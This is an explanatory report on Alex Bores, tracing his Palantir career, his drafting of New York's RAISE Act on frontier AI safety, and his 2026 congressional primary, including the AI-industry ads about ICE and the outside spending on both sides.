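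The idea may have been his, but it was dropped from the amended law. That law counts the computing a developer uses for fine-tuning and other changes to an existing model, but it doesn't mention distillation, so the lab's $8 million model would probably fall outside it.

### The thresholds and California

We can infer less about Bores from the thresholds, because a California bill, SB 1047, had already used both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Scott Wiener, a state senator and lawyer with no career in computing, wrote that bill and SB 53, the law that California passed in 2025 and that New York then followed in its amendments. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the $500 million revenue test is identical in the two laws.

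Other parts of the March text also had precedents in SB 1047, including yearly outside audits and protection for employees who report dangers. The text also exempted a product where the act would "strictly conflict" with a developer's contract with a federal agency. SB 1047 had almost the same exemption, so the clause need not reflect Bores's background in federal contracting. It was gone from the New York bill by June.

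Bores connects his career to the drafting of the RAISE Act in general terms. He told City & State (2025) that he came from the tech industry and knew that rules are sometimes "written in a way that's impossible to comply with". He said all the major AI companies had seen one or two drafts and that he took their feedback into account.

The changes between March and June fit this. The sponsors added the $5 million minimum for distilled models, dropped the outside audits, and defined a model's cost as the cost of its final training run, which is easier to calculate than the cost of every experiment before it. These changes could come from an engineer who wanted a workable law or from a legislator with no technical training who was under pressure from the industry, and we can't tell which from the bill texts.

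Bores also had a co-author, Gounardes, who had already sponsored New York's child data protection act and has continued to work on AI safety. In May 2026 Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which would require DIGIT to set minimum standards for safety plans by July 2028. In late October he and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a much stronger bill, the RAISE Act 2.0. Bores's background may explain why he took up the subject and how he talked to companies about it, but it isn't needed to explain why New York has a law like this.

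### Safety plans and guardrails

Bores says he wanted Palantir's ICE contract to limit deportation work, and he complained that the company's executives could decline to promise this. The RAISE Act requires large developers to write a safety plan. Like the contract limits he wanted, the plan puts a promise about the use of powerful software in writing, where someone can enforce it.

This comparison is also an inference, and it is weaker in the details. Palantir would have limited what its customer could do, and both sides would have had to agree. Under the RAISE Act, a developer mainly limits itself, and the state enforces what the developer wrote. A contractual ban on deportation work is specific, whereas a safety plan can leave the developer a lot of room to decide what is too dangerous, and the developer can rewrite the plan without the state's consent.

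The wording also suggests that Bores was not the source of the part of the law most like an enforceable contract. The June text required developers to "implement" a written plan. The amended law also requires them to "comply with" the plan, and makes breaking it a violation in its own right. That change came in with the amendments modeled on California's law.

The March text was more closely linked to his experience at Palantir. It barred large developers from punishing employees who warned the company or the attorney general about a serious risk, and it let those employees go to court. Bores says he raised objections inside Palantir without success. But safety laws often include whistleblower protection, and the June text left it out.

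### Supporters, critics and the bill's grasp of AI

Much of the argument over the act was about regulation in general. Supporters called it a necessary guardrail, while critics warned that it could slow innovation and fracture national policy, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. A White House official told Spangler in September 2026 that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hurt the United States in the AI race. New York's decision to follow California partly answers this objection, because companies can now prepare for two similar laws.

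In the City & State interview, Bores said the bill was not meant to penalize companies or stop research. He said most companies already did most of what it required, and a legal minimum would remove the economic incentive to rush ahead and neglect safety. This is a good answer to the claim that the bill would be a heavy burden. It also means the bill would not change much at first, and its value lies in keeping companies from dropping their precautions later.

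Hochul made the criticism most relevant to the drafting when she wrote in her signing memo that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine reported. She had a point about the legal standards. The June text required "appropriate safeguards" against an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and left the courts to work out what that meant. The parts that required knowledge of AI were much more exact, such as the number of operations, the way to calculate a training run's cost, and the definition of distillation. The amended law gives developers a clearer list of topics to cover, but it doesn't specify how safe a model has to be.

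Under the revenue test, a company that raised billions of dollars and trained a very powerful model without selling anything would not count as a large developer. The June text didn't have this gap. The RAISE Act 2.0 would close it by covering companies that have spent more than $1 billion on developing frontier models over three years. It would also bring back outside checks, by state-licensed examiners.

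Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that these examiners need the same kind of technical background as the companies' researchers, so that companies can't run "circles around them". He said outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had only a few days and limited access to company information.

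## The Palantir years in the 2026 campaign and after

In October 2025 Bores entered the race for New York's 12th congressional district, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district covers the middle of Manhattan and is safely Democratic, so the primary on June 23, 2026 would in practice decide the seat. Bores raised $1.2 million on his first day. When someone on X asked how much of it came from people connected to Palantir, he answered that employees had given $15,200, City & State reported. That was a little over 1 percent of the total and didn't include donations from former employees.

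Some Democrats were starting to give away donations from Palantir employees. In *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*, Wright described two Colorado members of Congress who promised to offset years of these donations by giving tens of thousands of dollars to groups that support immigrants. Bores had to explain his job at Palantir as well as donations. He had worked there for over four years and had made quitting a central part of his message.

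### A computer scientist in Congress

Bores argued that the AI industry could not dismiss him as a politician who didn't understand its products. If elected, he would be "only the second Democrat in Congress with a computer ...", according to TechCrunch's *AI companies are spending millions*.

That count is right on a strict definition. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has a computer science degree from Stanford. Senator Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat and former programmer, has a two-year degree in computing and information technology, and Bores would have been third if that counts. The count also leaves out Republicans such as Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence. But Bores's broader point holds on any of these counts, since very few of the 535 voting members of Congress have this training.

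In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, a June 2026 essay for The Nation, Bores rounded up his time in the industry, writing that he had spent "nearly a decade in the tech industry" before running for the Assembly. He announced that campaign a little over seven years after joining Palantir. He also argued that the industry's opposition was "a credential", because AI companies don't want "someone who understands their business regulating their business". This is a good campaign line but a doubtful account of their motives, because his opponents' stated complaint was about his law, and they could have made it against a sponsor who had never written code.

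During the campaign Bores published an AI policy framework with 43 points in eight areas, covering much more than the RAISE Act, which focuses on catastrophic risk. He drew on his training, for example, in his approach to deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings made with AI. Fortune (2025) reported that he called them "a solvable problem" on the podcast Odd Lots. He wanted the industry to adopt a cryptographic method similar to the one that made online banking possible, instead of teaching people to spot glitches.

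Bores has in mind C2PA, a standard that is free to use. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record to a file, stating where the file came from and how it was edited. If anyone alters the picture afterward without updating the record, the signature no longer matches, and software can warn the viewer. The method can't prove that an unsigned picture is fake, since most genuine photographs have no record and a website can strip it out. It would work well only if most cameras and platforms used it, which is why Bores treats deepfakes as a problem of adoption. Calling the problem "solvable" is optimistic, but the technique is real and he identified the main obstacle to it.

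AI safety groups talked more about the RAISE Act, the law Bores had sponsored, than about his degree. Public First, a network that former members of Congress Brad Carson and Chris Stewart set up to oppose Leading the Future, cited the act early on when it described Bores as the kind of candidate it might support. Its affiliate Jobs and Democracy later gave the same reason for its spending.

### "Powered by Bores' tech"

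Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would target Bores. Think Big, its affiliate for Democratic primaries, spent nearly $120,000 on a first ad in December and had spent $326,000 on a second by late January, according to City & State. The second ad was about ICE. It came out as protesters, including Bores's rival Micah Lasher, were going to Minneapolis after federal agents killed two people there.

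The narrator said Bores had earned hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE, enabling ICE and powering their deportations". The narrator also said that he was now "running from his past" and that "ICE is powered by Bores' tech."

The sum is plausible as total pay for more than four years in technical and leadership jobs, though Bores has not published his earnings. The ad said he earned it through work for ICE, but there is no public evidence that he built anything for the agency or sold anything to it, and he says he never worked on the contract. He did help lead Palantir's federal business, so "selling" would have been fair if the narrator had named the Justice Department instead.

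"Powered by Bores' tech" is the least defensible line, because it is in the present tense. Bores had left Palantir almost seven years earlier, and ICE has since moved on to newer Palantir products. The best case for the line is that some of his work, such as the database software he helped patent, may have been used in ICE's system, though the same may be true of many other Palantir engineers' work.

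As for running from his past, the ad showed his own LinkedIn page, and he had discussed Palantir with a local reporter in 2022.

Whether Bores "enabled" ICE is arguable because the word is vague. He stayed at Palantir for two years after the ICE work became controversial, and his work helped a company that ICE relied on. His lawyers overstated the opposite case in a cease-and-desist letter to Think Big, where they called it false to say that he had ever "enabled, worked for, or profited from supporting ICE". Palantir paid his salary partly out of what ICE paid Palantir, though that share was small. The case management contract was worth about $8 million a year, and FALCON brought in more, while the company's revenue in 2018 was roughly $595 million.

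Ezra Klein played Think Big's ad at the start of his interview with Bores on The Ezra Klein Show and said that, apart from Bores having worked at Palantir, it was "not what you might call true". Michelle Goldberg wrote in a New York Times column, *A Congressional Candidate Feared by the Tech Oligarchs*, that the ad might have made her think twice if she lived in the district. She gave the accurate version of the charge, which is that Bores led a government team at Palantir until 2019, while the company was working with ICE.

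The ad campaign continued after the letter. By mid-February, when Bloomberg Law published its disputed report on how Bores left Palantir, the group had spent more than $1 million on ads criticizing him. Josh Vlasto, who works for both Leading the Future and Think Big, responded to the letter by calling on Bores to disclose which products he had worked on, whether ICE used them, and what Palantir had paid him. Those are reasonable questions, but his group had already run ads asserting answers to them.

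Criticism also came from outside the AI industry. In January Kirsten John Foy, who runs the civil rights nonprofit Arc of Justice, said New York could not reject ICE while electing people whose careers were "deeply embedded in the very machinery that sustains it". City & State asked Foy whether he was working with another candidate or a PAC, and he did not answer.

### Who paid for the ads, and why

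Bores's best reply to Leading the Future's attacks on his work at Palantir was to point to the group's donors. Joe Lonsdale, a Trump supporter who co-founded Palantir and made a fortune from it, backed the group and had helped launch it.

Bores overstated Lonsdale's role when he told Fast Company that "the cofounder of Palantir started a Super PAC", as if Lonsdale had done so alone. Wright reported that Leading the Future raised about $50 million in the second half of 2025, including $25 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. CNN corrected its story to say that Palantir's current executives were not among the group's donors. Vlasto said Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the affiliate that works in Republican primaries, and not to Think Big. If so, Lonsdale's money probably didn't pay for the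 ICE ad, although he was funding the same network.

Leading the Future's own reasons for opposing Bores concerned AI regulation, not immigration. Vlasto accused Bores of wanting to "hand AI oversight to Albany bureaucrats" to please "doomer supporters" (people who expect AI to end in catastrophe). Jesse Hunt, a strategist for the group, said that differing state rules would hold back American companies. Just before the primary, a spokesperson told The New Republic, for its article *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, that the group wanted a national framework and that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong."

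Even if the denial is true, Bores can still have a valid argument. A group can support one federal law and oppose every state law, which would leave very little regulation if the federal law is weak or never passes. The important question is which rules the group would accept, and the statement did not name any.

The group's dispute with Bores was over AI, but it ran ads about ICE, probably because attacking him for writing the RAISE Act might have won him votes. The New Republic reported a June 2025 poll in which 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the act.

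Several of the current and former Palantir employees who spoke to Fast Company thought the ads had less to do with immigration enforcement than with politics inside the tech industry. According to Developments Today, employees were using a Slack channel to share the campaign material they received, in the same weeks that colleagues were pressing the company's leaders about its current ICE work.

### The money behind Bores

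Tech money also supported Bores, and his rivals made this their main attack. At a televised debate on June 4, Lasher said Bores was telling voters "half the story" by leaving out his support from Anthropic, the AI company behind Claude, and $3.5 million from "a crypto billionaire" (Chris Larsen, a co-founder of Ripple). Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, called Bores's proposed AI regulation "a dream come true" for tech companies. Izaguirre (2026) noted in *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated* that three of the five commercials in one break were about Bores. Think Big's ad no longer mentioned ICE and instead claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him.

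Lasher had a fair point about the scale, though the Anthropic link was indirect. The company gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind Jobs and Democracy, and has said the group could not use the money in federal elections. Unions and the Working Families Party also helped fund a super PAC on his side.

The published totals differ because people counted different groups on different dates. *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) gives the largest total, which covers outside spending on every candidate.

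| What the total covers | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Four super PACs helping Bores | Early June | $6.5 million |
| Public First Action's spending in the race (The New Republic) | Just before the primary | $10 million |
| Groups backing Bores, as counted by Leading the Future | Just before the primary | $21 million |
| All outside money in the race (Gioino) | September | More than $40 million |
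| Leading the Future's spending against Bores | October 26 | $8.16 million |

The October figure is the best estimate of spending on the attack, since it came four months after the vote. It is less than the $10 million in the title of Bores's essay, which was the amount the group had pledged. His supporters' total is less certain, but was probably between $10 million and $21 million. The groups helping Bores therefore appear to have outspent Leading the Future over the whole campaign.

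### The result

Lasher won with 41,940 votes, or 38.9 percent. Bores came second with 37,637, or 34.9 percent, and Schlossberg was a distant third.

There seems to be no public poll that asked voters whether Palantir affected their choice. The New Republic suggested beforehand that the job might put some people off, but offered no data. Ordinary polls show that his support did not collapse under the ads. The polling firm GQR put Bores at 11 percent around the beginning of March and 26 percent in mid-May. Hart Research found a much smaller rise, from 19 percent in March to 21 percent in May. Izaguirre thought the attacks had raised his profile, and Bores's campaign had said much the same since November. But millions of dollars' worth of favorable ads also ran during these months, and nobody can tell from the polls how much faster his support would have risen without the ICE ad.

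Bores did best in the younger parts of the district, such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards. Lasher won the Upper West Side easily and took many Upper East Side precincts that observers had expected to go to Bores, who represents part of that neighborhood in the Assembly. This is weak evidence that the ICE ad did not work mainly on young left-wing voters, since one would then expect Bores to have done worse in the younger areas. But neighborhood totals don't show how individuals voted, and older Democrats may also have disliked the Palantir connection.

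Bores lost by 4,303 votes, so he would have won if about 2,200 Lasher voters had switched to him. With a margin that small, Palantir could have made the difference, but so could many other factors. Lasher had the support of Nadler, former mayor Michael Bloomberg and many of the district's influential Democratic clubs (Nichols, *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*, 2026). The candidates' views on Israel were a key focus of the race, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). Voters who wanted AI regulation could also choose Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

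### Who Decides

On September 15, 2026, Bores launched a nonprofit called Who Decides with his former chief of staff, Anna Myers. It had raised $10 million and hoped to raise another $20 million in 2027. He told Gioino that he wanted to bring together AI advocacy groups that Democrats already trust and help them agree on a minimum set of demands. The nonprofit will work through existing organizations in 11 battleground states. Bores said that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary, and that only Democrats had approached him so far.

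Others still mention Bores's years at Palantir when they introduce him, and they have simplified the story over time. On December 4, 2026, Legal AF promoted an interview with a blurb, in its own words rather than his, crediting him with "unique insights into AI safety" from working at Palantir. By his own account, the company was hostile to AI when he worked there. The blurb also wrongly claimed that he left to seek office and regulate the industry. He ran three years later, and his main technology proposal was a privacy law.
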